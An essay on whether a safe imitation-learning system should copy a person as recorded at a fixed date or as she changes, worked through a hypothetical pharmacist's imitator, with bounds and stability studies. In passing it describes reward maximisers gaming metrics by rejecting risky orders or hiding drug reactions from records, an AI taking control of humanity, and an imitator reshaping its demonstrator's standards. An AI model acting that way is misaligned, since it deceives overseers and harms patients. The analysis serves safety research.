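# Frozen snapshot versus evolving person as the target of a safe imitator

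## Why copy a person, and which version of the person

Imitation learning trains a program to act as an expert does. Engineers record what the expert did in a range of situations, then fit a model to those examples so that it can choose actions in situations the examples didn't cover. Roboticists like the method because people can often show what they want when they can't write it as code. Some AI safety researchers like it because, they argue, a system that does only what a trustworthy human would do should be about as safe as that human.

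The phrase "what a trustworthy human would do" doesn't specify a time, but people change as they learn, get rusty and pick up habits from colleagues. An engineer can build a system that copies a person as she was when the recording stopped, or one that keeps checking with her and follows her as she changes. After a few years, the two systems may give opposite answers to the same question.

### A pharmacist and her imitator

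Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves or rejects 200 drug orders a day. For each order, she weighs the factors that *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists as part of order verification, including the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, and the drug's dose, route, frequency and duration. The hospital records a year of her decisions, up to a fixed date of 31 December. Over 250 working days, that makes 50,000 decisions. From 1 January, she hands most orders to a program trained on that record and handles the rest herself.

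The pharmacist in the example is invented, but hospitals already have records that could train such a program. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a model fitted to a hospital's anticoagulant orders from 2020, which predicts whether a new order would need a pharmacist to intervene. Pharmacists at that hospital review every medication order in advance and log their reasons when they intervene, so the training labels are their own past judgements. The model supports the pharmacists' review, whereas the program in the example makes the decision itself.

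Researchers call the pharmacist the *demonstrator*, the human whose behaviour the system copies, and the program the *imitator*. Engineers train the imitator to choose each action with the same probability that the pharmacist would, because people aren't perfectly consistent. She might approve a borderline dose seven times in ten, and a good imitator would then approve it about as often. A single entry in the record doesn't show that figure, since it holds only a yes or a no. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), distinguishes imitation from neighbouring methods by the fact that the learner receives the action the expert took, without the probabilities behind it.

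A *history* is the sequence of past actions and observations available to the imitator. For the pharmacist, it would contain every order received, the patient details, each decision, and any laboratory results. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every possible history. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, write it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. Their histories also include whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose each past action. Because h keeps growing, a person can behave differently in March than in January while following one policy, provided the history includes whatever changed her behaviour.

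The last term is *query*, a step at which the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator and learns from the answer. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and tends to query when the most credible ones disagree. They tried it on a toy problem in which a travel agent whose habits never change picks restaurants for three clients. The clients quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

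### Copying instead of maximising

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the designers specify a reward, a number that goes up when things go well, and the system adjusts its behaviour over thousands or millions of steps to collect more of it. It is hard to specify a reward that matches what the designers want. Suppose the hospital rewards a system for every day without a recorded drug reaction. The system could score very well by rejecting every order that carries any risk, or by keeping reactions out of the records. The designers can rule out each of these strategies once they have thought of it, but a strong maximiser may well find one they haven't. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, warn that the results can be very bad even when the reward only rarely departs from what the designers want.

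An imitator has no such number to maximize. It is trained only to resemble the demonstrator, and she doesn't reject every risky order, so doing that would count as an error. It also copies her mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that the method does not in general aim to beat the expert or find better strategies, though they list exceptions.

Imitators with only ordinary human skill could still have a large combined effect. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post from around 2019, starts from the observation that imitations of people could think much faster than people do and run in great numbers. Its author hoped that enough of them might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A safety argument for imitators therefore has to cover systems with far more reach than a single person.

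The case for copying a person doesn't automatically cover today's chatbots. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors describe the leading language models of 2025 as reinforcement learners that are penalized for moving away from a "base policy" that only predicts. They also argue that this penalty stops being a reliable control on an advanced system when the base policy is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. What follows concerns pure imitators, which have no reward to pursue.

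### The case for thinking an imitator safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, give the most direct version of the argument. It concerns one outcome, in which an AI gains total control over humanity and then causes or permits human extinction. In premises it runs roughly like this:

1. No human has ever had total control over humanity, and very few humans who got it would accept extinction.
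2. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
3. An advanced imitator will be a good imitation, which means hard to tell from a human.
4. So an advanced imitator very probably won't do this.

The conclusion is narrow and does not rule out all harm. A perfect copy of the pharmacist will occasionally approve an order that harms a patient, because she occasionally does.

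The first half of the first premise, that nobody has taken over the world, is good evidence about what people have managed to do, but weaker evidence about what they would do with the means. A large number of fast imitators might have means that no person ever had. The argument would then rest mostly on the second half of the premise, that hardly anyone would accept extinction. That seems right, but no one has ever had such means, so there is no record of how people behave with them to train on.

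The third premise requires more than a low error rate on old cases. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the standard weakness of learning from demonstrations, which is that a small error leads to a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where the next error is more likely. If the pharmacist's imitator departs from her judgement on one order in a thousand, it does so once every five days, and each departure changes what comes next. For example, a patient is now on a drug the pharmacist would have refused, and the follow-up order is one she would never have seen. Christiano also argues in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't copy a person exactly, what happens depends on how it approximates that goal, and "imitate the human" doesn't specify how.

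Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six objections. In some, a planning process inside the imitator takes over its output to pursue its own ends. In others, the learner settles on a wrong explanation of its data. Krueger raised a worry of this second kind in 2019, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that a system trained to copy human decisions would learn to plan, perhaps better and more ruthlessly than any human. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to learn that people don't plan that way.

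All six objections ask whether the imitator will match its target. Suppose it does, perfectly. Somebody still has to say what the target was.

### Which human?

Cohen and Hutter come closest to addressing this question when they describe how a neural network learns to imitate. Engineers train the network on historical contexts and actions, then deploy it to predict what humans would do in "arbitrary contexts". The recorded actions all predate deployment, but the new contexts may come from any time, including years after the record ends. For a context that late, "what a human would do" could mean what the people in the record would have done if they had faced it, or what people at that later time would do.

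On avoiding human extinction, the outcome Cohen and Hutter had in mind, the frozen snapshot and the evolving person mostly agree. No human of 2015 or 2026 has caused extinction, so a person from either year can serve as the model. The agreement is less certain over decades, because their first premise generalises from people who have lived so far. Those people don't include anyone who has worked beside imitators for twenty years, or anyone moved unchanged from the record into the world of twenty years later, as a snapshot would be. For ordinary decisions, such as whether to approve a dose, the snapshot and the evolving person can differ within months.

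Some existing designs freeze the imitator after training and others keep training it, usually for reasons that have little to do with the person changing. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them things, record what they type, fit a model to it and then "freeze the policy once we’re satisfied". In the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues, training never ends. Queries become rarer, but the imitator can always make another. They keep training open because the situations an imitator meets may shift after deployment until the training data no longer fit. Other work in the field divides the same way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents imitation as learning from demonstrations in "a static dataset", whereas the interactive methods that *Physical AI* covers use a live expert to label situations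 that the learner has wandered into. These methods also address a problem with the situations rather than with the expert.

The definitions make it easy to overlook that the expert may change. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define the goal as approximating the expert's policy, a single function from the present state to the probabilities of actions. The function does not depend on time, so it cannot represent an expert who acts differently in the same state next year.

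### How the pharmacist changes

By summer the woman at the hospital differs somewhat from the woman in the record. New drugs have arrived that she never ruled on before 31 December, and the advice on old ones has been revised. She also changes through doing the job. For example, a patient bleeds after she approves two drugs together, and from then on she checks that pair more carefully.

Working with the imitator also changes her. If it sends back ten orders a day, she needs twenty working days to see as many as she used to see in one, and skills that depended on volume may fade. She also sees what the imitator approves. If she comes to treat its decisions as normal and relaxes her standards to match, her answers to its queries partly reflect its own earlier output.

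Either the pharmacist in the record or the present one can be the safer target, depending on what has changed since the record was made. Suppose that in June the hospital lowers the maximum dose of an anticoagulant for patients with weak kidneys, and in July an order arrives that is above the new limit but below the old one. The pharmacist in the record approved orders like it every time, but in July she would reject it. Now suppose that by the following year she has stopped checking for kidney problems because she has grown used to the imitator catching them. She would then approve an order that is dangerous because of the patient's weak kidneys, which the pharmacist in the record would have rejected.

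The hospital has to decide whether the imitator should copy the pharmacist as she was on 31 December or as she is today. It could also let a copy of the December pharmacist go on learning, or aim for the person she would have become without the imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument transfers a property from a human to a machine, so what the machine gets depends on which version of the human is chosen. If the hospital chooses the December pharmacist, it can study her decisions before switching the system on, but any gap that later opens between those decisions and good practice will remain in the system. If it chooses today's pharmacist, her answers to queries can close that gap, but they will also reflect everything else that has happened to her since December, including the imitator's effects on her.

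The test for a good copy also depends on whether the imitator should match the frozen snapshot or the evolving person. Suppose the imitator approves an anticoagulant order that the pharmacist would have approved when the record was made but would reject in July. An examiner who compares the imitator with the record would mark the approval correct, while one who compares it with the pharmacist in July would mark it as an error.

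## What "the human's behaviour" means when the human changes

Testing the imitator requires a target that gives a probability for every order, and "what the pharmacist would do" is too vague to be one. Her decision depends on the order and on everything that has happened to her up to then. The imitator can see some of that in the history, such as last month's orders and laboratory results, but it can't see the rest, such as how she slept, what a colleague told her over lunch, or whether she is grieving.

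Write B(a | x, h, u) for the probability that she takes action a on order x. Here h is the visible history and u stands for every influence on her that the history leaves out. (The earlier notation, π(a | h), treated the current order as the last entry in the history.) Let h₀ and u₀ be the visible history and the hidden influences as they stood on 31 December, h and u the same things today, and h′ and u′ what they would be today if the AI had never influenced her. The four possible targets put different inputs into the same function:

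- The *fixed-record target* is B(a | x, h₀, u₀), her response to the order as she stood on 31 December. Nothing that happens afterwards changes it.
- The *frozen-learner target* is B(a | x, h, u₀). The December pharmacist goes on reading the growing history and reacts to it as she was then disposed to react, but nothing outside the history reaches her.
- The *tracked target* is B(a | x, h, u), the actual pharmacist today with every hidden influence included. The imitator follows her by sending queries.
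- The *counterfactual target* is B(a | x, h′, u′), the pharmacist as she would be today without the AI's influence. Her life without it could have gone several ways, so the target is an average over them.

The word *snapshot* covers both the fixed record and the frozen learner, since each belongs to a date.

Suppose that on 31 December she would approve a pair of drugs nine times in ten. In March a patient on that pair bleeds, and the bleed is recorded in the history. The December pharmacist would approve the pair four times in ten after seeing that record. In May the real pharmacist attends a course that the hospital doesn't log, and her rate falls to two in ten. It would have fallen to one in ten if she hadn't watched the imitator approve the same pair every week. The four targets then give approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same order on the same day.

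*Staleness* is the gap between a snapshot and what the person would do now. It is 0.7 for the fixed record and 0.2 for the frozen learner. The gap can be small even after a lot has happened, because changes can cancel. If the course had persuaded her that the March bleed was a fluke, she might be back at 0.9, and the fixed record would match her by accident.

The same choice comes up for systems that maximise a reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets a person's reward function vary with her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It compares eight objectives that differ in which state's reward function they use to score each step. One uses her reward function at the start, another uses the one she has at that step, and a third uses the one she would have had if the AI had done nothing.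 These correspond roughly to the snapshot, tracked and counterfactual targets. A further objective uses her reward function at the end of the process, but an imitator can't copy the person she will be then because that person doesn't exist yet.

None of the eight distinguishes the fixed record from the frozen learner, though a discussion in the appendix comes close. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when she wants something different only because she has learned a fact. A frozen learner fits that intuition because it takes in new facts but responds to them as the December pharmacist would.

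### Learning and drift

Much of what looks like change in a person is the same policy responding to new events. The pharmacist approved the drug pair in February and hesitates over it in April because she has since seen a bleed, but it was already true in December that she would hesitate after seeing one. Cohen and colleagues rely on this when they write that a policy in their setting "may qualitatively change over time", meaning that it can depend on the whole history, whereas in simpler models it depends only on the latest step.

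*Drift* is change in the demonstrator that the visible history doesn't account for. In the notation above, it is the difference between B(a | x, h, u) and B(a | x, h, u₀). The May course caused drift, while the March bleed caused learning. If the demonstrator never drifts, the frozen learner and the tracked target are the same, and the only open question is whether an imitator can learn as she does.

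The standard term "non-stationary" covers both policies that depend on time and policies that depend on past states. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state. For example, steering right is useful whenever a racing car is about to leave the road on the left. A robot arm that has to match a demonstrated speed throughout a movement often needs a non-stationary policy, one that depends on time. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) also applies "non-stationary" to any policy that maps a sequence of past states to an action, and reports that the field concentrates on stationary agents. By that usage, the pharmacist is non-stationary if her memory of a bleed affects her decisions, even if she never drifts. The fixed record has the stationary form, P(A | s).

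Learning in this sense doesn't have to improve decisions. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, cite evidence that people starting a task give too much weight to rare events and later neglect them if none occur. They model a decision-maker whose choice depends on the present case and the history of earlier cases, actions and outcomes, and apply the model to decisions about accepting donated livers. The model assumes "mutual observability", meaning that the observer sees exactly the information the decision-maker has when she acts. They concede that this generally can't be verified, but say that without it, an accurate description of how the person decides is impossible. In the pharmacist's case, the assumption would require that u never affects her decisions, which isn't true of anyone with a life outside work.

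Drift can technically be removed by defining the pharmacist's behaviour as what a good forecaster would predict from the visible history alone. The forecaster could estimate how likely she is to approve each order by averaging over the hidden events that might have occurred. If she suddenly rejected ten ordinary orders in a row, the forecaster would suspect that something had happened and adjust. The resulting rule is a single function of the visible history, but it describes the forecaster's best guess. It would give the same probability for two pharmacists with identical histories, one grieving and one not, although they would behave differently.

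So the line between learning and drift depends on what the hospital logs. If it logs the course and its contents, the course becomes visible to a frozen learner, which would respond to it as the December pharmacist would have. The December pharmacist was also disposed to behave in a certain way after a head injury, so a frozen learner that received a full account of the injury would, by definition, have to reproduce the impairment. More logging brings the frozen learner closer to the tracked person in every respect, including impairments.

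### Six things that could happen to her

The table applies the four definitions to the same six events, on the assumption that the hospital's system logs drug notices and the imitator's decisions but nothing about the pharmacist's private life or outside training.

| Event | Fixed record | Frozen learner | Tracked person | Counterfactual person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug is approved (learning) | Has no recorded answer | Decides as the December pharmacist would after reading the notice | Decides as she does now | Decides as she does now, unless the AI affected what she learned about the drug |
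| She takes a course (drift) | Ignores the course | Ignores the course | Applies the course | Applies the course if she would have taken it anyway |
| Her husband dies (drift) | Decides as in December | Decides as before his death | Decides as she does in grief | Decides as she does in grief |
| She suffers a head injury (drift) | Decides as in December | Decides as before the injury | Decides with impaired judgement | Decides with impaired judgement |
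| She adopts the imitator's defaults (learning) | Keeps her December standards | Adopts the defaults, if she was already disposed to | Adopts the defaults | Keeps the standards she would have had without the imitator |
| She loses practice after a year of delegating (learning if the history shows who decided each order, otherwise drift) | Keeps her December skill | Loses skill if the history shows who decided | Decides with less skill | Decides with another year of full practice |

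The entries for the course and the head injury follow the same pattern. Both snapshots exclude the event, while the tracked person includes it. The counterfactual person also includes it if the AI had no part in it. A hospital would want the imitator to reflect the course but not the injury, and none of the four definitions does that. The counterfactual target removes only the AI's influence, so it keeps the effects of other misfortunes and may not represent the person at her best.

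The entry for the imitator's defaults is less intuitive. The fixed record protects against the AI's influence because it dates from before the AI arrived. The frozen learner dates from before then too, but it may not give the same protection, because the history it reads includes the imitator's decisions. If the December pharmacist tended to accept whatever she saw approved every day, then a faithful model of her that reads a year of the imitator's approvals will come to accept what the imitator approves.

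Loss of practice is a further difficulty because it depends on who made each decision. The pharmacist gets less practice when the imitator handles a thousand orders than when she handles them herself. The stronger guarantees that Cohen and colleagues prove assume a *fairness condition*, under which neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose past actions. A pharmacist who gets rusty through delegating breaks that condition, even if the hospital's logs are complete.

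### Where the definitions run out

The fixed record has no entry for the new drug. Engineers can fit a model to the 50,000 recorded decisions and have it produce a number, but that number comes from how the model generalises. They could instead ask how the December pharmacist would have responded to an order for a drug she had never heard of. She would probably have looked it up or rung a colleague, and an imitator that can only approve or reject orders can't do either.

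The date is also less exact than the definition suggests. A year of decisions comes from someone who was changing during that year, so the January and December entries may reflect different habits. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) studies people who learn while they demonstrate a task, such as someone who gets quicker at a robotics task as she comes to understand it. It finds evidence that treating such a person as unchanging makes inferences about what she wants less accurate. In most cases, modelling her as a learner was enough for good performance, even when the model got the details of her learning wrong. An imitator copies actions rather than inferring goals, but its data has the same problem. Fitting one unchanging rule to the whole year blends the pharmacist's habits from different times, and she may not have followed that blend on any single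 day.

In principle, a frozen learner has an answer for every history, but the histories soon become longer than anything a person could live through. At 50,000 orders a year, she would place two million in a forty-year career. If a thousand hospitals ran the same imitator at 200 orders a day each and pooled the history, it would reach two million orders in ten working days. By the end of the first year, the history would hold the equivalent of a thousand years of her work. The definition still specifies a number for a history that long, but no possible observation of her could show whether she would grow wiser or more rigid, or forget most of it.

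If the tracked person dies or leaves, the hospital can no longer query her. It can switch the imitator off, keep the last version (which turns it into a snapshot with a later date), or start querying her successor. Under the last option, the target is whoever holds the post, and it changes abruptly with each appointment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists generational change among the ways a society's values shift, alongside cultural drift and sudden changes in conditions. A target attached to a post would go through generational change even if no pharmacist changed her habits.

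The hospital can never query the counterfactual person, so it would have to estimate what she would do. It would first have to decide what "without the AI's influence" means. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that always does nothing, and acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to specify in practice. If the hospital had never installed the imitator, it might have hired a second pharmacist, bought a rival program, or worked the first pharmacist so hard that she quit, and she would be a different person today in each case.

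### Is one of them really her?

The tracked target has the strongest claim to be the person herself. "What would she do?" is a question about somebody, and the only candidate who exists is the woman who works at the hospital now. The hospital can ask her for reasons, and she can object to what the imitator does in her place. Being worse at some things than she was last year doesn't make her someone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this view some support. It objects that treating a person as a series of time-slices to be weighed against each other ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. The same objection applies to preferring the December slice to the present woman.

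But identifying which of the four targets is her doesn't settle which one the hospital should copy. All four use the same function B, and B's output for any set of inputs is a fact about her. The targets differ in their inputs, and no fact about her settles which inputs to use. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point against the proposal to include the person's cognitive state in the description of the situation and then use a single reward function. The proposal either implicitly uses the person's judgment at each moment or leaves open whose judgment to use.

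They also argue that the mathematics may not show which choice, if any, is correct. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want now but would want once he believed them. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad of once she has energy. The two cases have the same formal structure. Most people will side with the original Bob and the energetic Diana, so a rule that always favours the earlier person, or always the later one, gets one of the cases wrong. The pharmacist's course and her head injury are a similar pair.

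Real data can be just as ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports two groups of people whose moral choices became more regular over repeated sessions and drew on fewer features of each case. They may have stopped thinking through all the information, in which case an AI should arguably follow their earlier choices. Or they may have settled what they believed, which favours the later ones. Similarly, if a pharmacist checks four things per order in June and two in December, choosing which behaviour to imitate requires knowing why she changed, and her decisions alone won't show whether she has become efficient or careless.

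When two versions of a person differ only in that one knows more, there is an obvious reason to imitate the better-informed one, and most of what changes a pharmacist's decisions on doses is probably new knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that people also change through adaptation, deliberate effort or a transformed outlook. Suppose that after her husband's death the pharmacist comes to care more about sparing dying patients pain and less about the small added risk from a higher dose. She hasn't learned any fact about the drug that the December version missed, and neither version is more rational, so rationality can't be the basis for choosing between them.

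Choosing the tracked target by default also makes the tests less informative. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure based only on whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has shaped what they want. The same applies to an imitator scored on its agreement with the pharmacist today, which gets full marks whether it has learned her standards or she has absorbed its own.

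That leaves the hospital with a normative choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should answer to the standards of its role, which stakeholders would negotiate, rather than to any individual's preferences. This works fairly well for a pharmacist. Her profession expects her to keep up with new evidence and not to practise with impaired judgement, so the course should count but the injury shouldn't.

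Copying a person was attractive because nobody had to write down what good behaviour is. If the hospital can state the standard of a good pharmacist, it could apply that standard to the orders directly instead of copying her. I don't think this objection fully succeeds.

Choosing between versions of a person takes much less knowledge than specifying what she should do. A hospital manager who doesn't know the right dose for a patient can still tell that a pharmacist with a serious head injury shouldn't set it.

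## Copying the person as recorded at a fixed date

The easiest version of the pharmacist to choose is the one already on file. Engineers fit the imitator to her 50,000 decisions, stop training on 31 December and install the result. The argument that this is safe has four premises:

1. The hospital can test the imitator before using it, and what it tests is what it installs.
2. A guarantee about the imitator refers to a fixed object, the pharmacist as she was on 31 December.
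3. Anyone with a copy of the imitator can reproduce its decisions.
4. Nothing the imitator does later can change the standard it has to meet.

If all four hold, what the hospital learns in December about how well the imitator matches its target will still be true a year later.

Safety testing of language models already depends on a freeze of this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying. Because the model doesn't learn from its users, a government institute can test it and publish a report that describes what they get. The piece contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. The assistant refuses to write malware when the evaluators test it. Over the next six months, some users object to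 its refusals, many for legitimate reasons, and it learns to give way more often. The evaluators' report then no longer describes the model in use. An imitator that learned from doctors' complaints about rejected orders could likewise drift from the version that was tested.

An evaluation of a frozen model can go out of date before the next version, although the piece treats it as valid until then. The model stays the same, but the test cases can stop matching what doctors prescribe. If the hospital tests the imitator on 5,000 of last year's orders, it learns very little about how the imitator will handle a drug that arrives in March.

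A fixed target also makes the guarantee definite. Whether "For any order, the imitator's approval probability is within 0.001 of the December pharmacist's" is true doesn't depend on whether she later changes jobs or starts making worse decisions. Reviewers can go through her year of decisions, count the dangerous approvals and decide whether they trust her. They can't do this if the guarantee is to match whoever she is in five years, because she hasn't made those decisions yet. Cohen and Hutter's argument from the human record similarly relies on what people have already done.

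Reproducibility matters most after an accident. If a patient dies in June, an investigator can load the same version, enter the same order and history, and get the same probabilities. If the hospital stored the random numbers, she also gets the same decision. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a system learns in use, the cause could be the original training, the later learning or some interaction between them. Engineers can also restore the saved imitator before each order, so that it treats the last order of a long day exactly as if it were the first. But every copy repeats the same mistakes, so a thousand hospitals running one version would all share blind spots that would vary from one pharmacist to another.

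The fourth premise is the hardest for any other target to satisfy. The 50,000 recorded entries stay as they were, but even a frozen learner doesn't fully satisfy the premise, because the history it reads includes the imitator's decisions. The hospital can't renew this protection by making a new record a year later, because that record would describe someone who had spent the year working beside the imitator.

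### Staleness as a second source of error

An imitator of the December pharmacist can differ from the pharmacist today because it may have copied her badly or she may have changed since. If the hospital measures both errors by *total variation distance*, the total error is at most their sum. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

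Write I for the imitator's distribution over actions on some order, D for the December pharmacist's and N for the pharmacist's now. For any event E,

|I(E) − N(E)| ≤ |I(E) − D(E)| + |D(E) − N(E)|.

The first term on the right can't exceed the distance between I and D, and the second can't exceed the distance between D and N. Since this holds for every event, it holds for the event on which I and N differ most. So

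distance(I, N) ≤ distance(I, D) + distance(D, N),

or in words, the imitator's distance from the present person is at most its copying error plus the staleness of the snapshot.

Suppose the copying error is 0.1% per decision and the pharmacist drifts by 0.5 percentage points a month, always in the same direction. The error from staleness then equals the copying error after 0.1/0.5 of a month, or about six days.

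| Time since the record ended | Copying error (points) | Staleness (points) | Distance from the present pharmacist, at most (points) | Orders out of 200 a day on which they need differ, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The last column assumes that the random parts of their decisions match as closely as possible. In practice they would also disagree on borderline orders that each decides partly at random, just as the pharmacist would disagree with herself.

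By the same inequality, the imitator is at least 5.9 points away from the present pharmacist after a year, because copying error can offset at most 0.1 points of the drift. Even if better training data or a bigger model eliminated the copying error, the gap would still be 6 points. These figures assume, pessimistically, that her approval rate drifts steadily in one direction. If it were as likely to rise as to fall by half a point each month, the typical gap after a year would be about 1.7 points.

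The choice of distance matters. Researchers often compare policies by *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence, on average, one policy's actions give that it is choosing rather than the other. In their work on reward maximisers, Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergences don't add up the way total variation distances do. Suppose the December pharmacist approves a certain drug pair once in a thousand times and the imitator copies this perfectly. In May she resolves never to approve it again. The total variation distance between the imitator and the present pharmacist is only 0.001, but the KL divergence from the imitator to her is infinite, because a single approval would prove that she wasn't deciding.

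Total variation has a different weakness: a small distance can include a dangerous difference. A copying error of 0.1% could consist of small deviations on harmless orders, or the imitator could be approving a lethal dose once in every thousand orders, about 50 times a year. An average staleness of 6 points could likewise mean that she has become slightly stricter about everything, or that she has completely reversed her decisions on 6% of orders.

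The bound also measures distance from the present pharmacist, which may not matter to the hospital. If reviewers trust the pharmacist as she was in December, they can say that the imitator's probability of approving a lethal dose is at most hers at that time plus 0.001, however much she has changed since. Staleness becomes a safety problem when a decision that was good in December has become a bad one, as with the anticoagulant order above the new kidney limit. It also weakens any defense of the imitator that relies on the present pharmacist's competence. But if she has had a head injury since December, staleness protects patients because the imitator copies her earlier judgment.

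### How stable people are over two weeks

The drift rate of half a point a month is invented. To get a real figure, researchers would have to ask people the same questions repeatedly over months or years, without an imitator that might influence their answers. The available studies cover about two weeks, and none follows pharmacists.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such study. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality inventory, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, inventory and games. They gave the same answer to 79.5% of the survey questions. Their personality scores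 correlated at 0.95 between the two occasions, and their choices in the games at 0.90.

The researchers compared these figures with the results of language models imitating each participant. Given a person's interview and her answers to other survey questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of her survey answers. An earlier run with GPT-4o matched 68.3%. A smaller model that the researchers also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2%. In the games, the correlation between the Opus simulations' choices and the participants' choices was only 0.45.

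Participants' agreement with themselves is the right benchmark for an imitator as this field defines one. If a person answers at random with fixed probabilities, a perfect copy, which answers with the same probabilities, will agree with her record exactly as often as she does. A program that always gives her most likely answer could score higher, but it would be a worse imitation. The simulations fall several points short of the benchmark, so their copying error is probably much larger than 0.1%. With imitators this inaccurate, the error from staleness would take far longer than six days to exceed the copying error. However, the simulations were built from only a few hours of material on each person, while the pharmacist's imitator has a year of her decisions.

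Some of the 20.5% of answers that changed reflect *answer noise* rather than drift, meaning that the same person with the same dispositions happens to answer differently. If someone answers yes to a question with probability p, and nothing about her changes, her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.88, this is about 79%. So a person who didn't change at all, and who gave her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 88% of the time, would repeat her answers about as often as Park and colleagues' participants did.

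Most of the noise in people's answers comes from close decisions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered on the screen. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer at least once on one or more of the six pairs.

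Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the controversial pairs participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a mean of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. They were also less stable when a model of their priorities scored the two patients about equally. This is fairly good news for a snapshot, since the approvals that would most worry a safety reviewer aren't close calls, and people hardly vary on clear cases over two weeks.

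Boerstler and colleagues then tested whether the way people decided changed from day to day. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction. In the larger study, the average was 79.6%. Some of the disagreement could come from fitting each model to only sixty answers, so the researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated decision-maker that always follows a fixed list of rules. Its models agreed with each other only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the apparent instability therefore appears even when the decision-maker never changes. The remaining nine points include both answer noise and real change, and this comparison can't separate the two.

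The follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, is larger and comes closer to measuring staleness. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six pairs repeated twice within each session as well as across sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

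The researchers then did roughly what the hospital does, training a model on one session and using it to predict the same person's later answers. For the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant after three of the four training sessions and just short of significance after the other. The trend was smaller for everyone else. A group of 55 people changed their answers often while their fitted models remained stable, as would happen with noise but no drift. So models of some people, but not others, seem to become less accurate within days, and a hospital can't know in advance which kind of person it has recorded.

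Interviews can show real change more directly, because people give their reasons. When interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asked participants to explain themselves, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. These changes look real rather than random, because the question led the participants to think of something they then considered important. A record can therefore also depend on how it was made, since someone who has to justify each decision may decide differently from someone who only clicks.

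Retests also barely detect slow, small drift. Suppose the pharmacist's approval probability for an order moves from p to q over a year. Her answers from the two dates will disagree slightly more often than two answers from the same date, and the excess is (p − q)². For a shift of 6 percentage points, the excess is only 0.36 of a point, so she would have to rule again on tens of thousands of orders before anyone could distinguish it from chance. If she had instead completely reversed herself on 6% of orders, average staleness would be the same 6 points, but the excess disagreement would also be 6 points and easy to see. The hospital might still notice gradual drift in her overall approval rate, unless she was getting stricter about some drugs and laxer about others.

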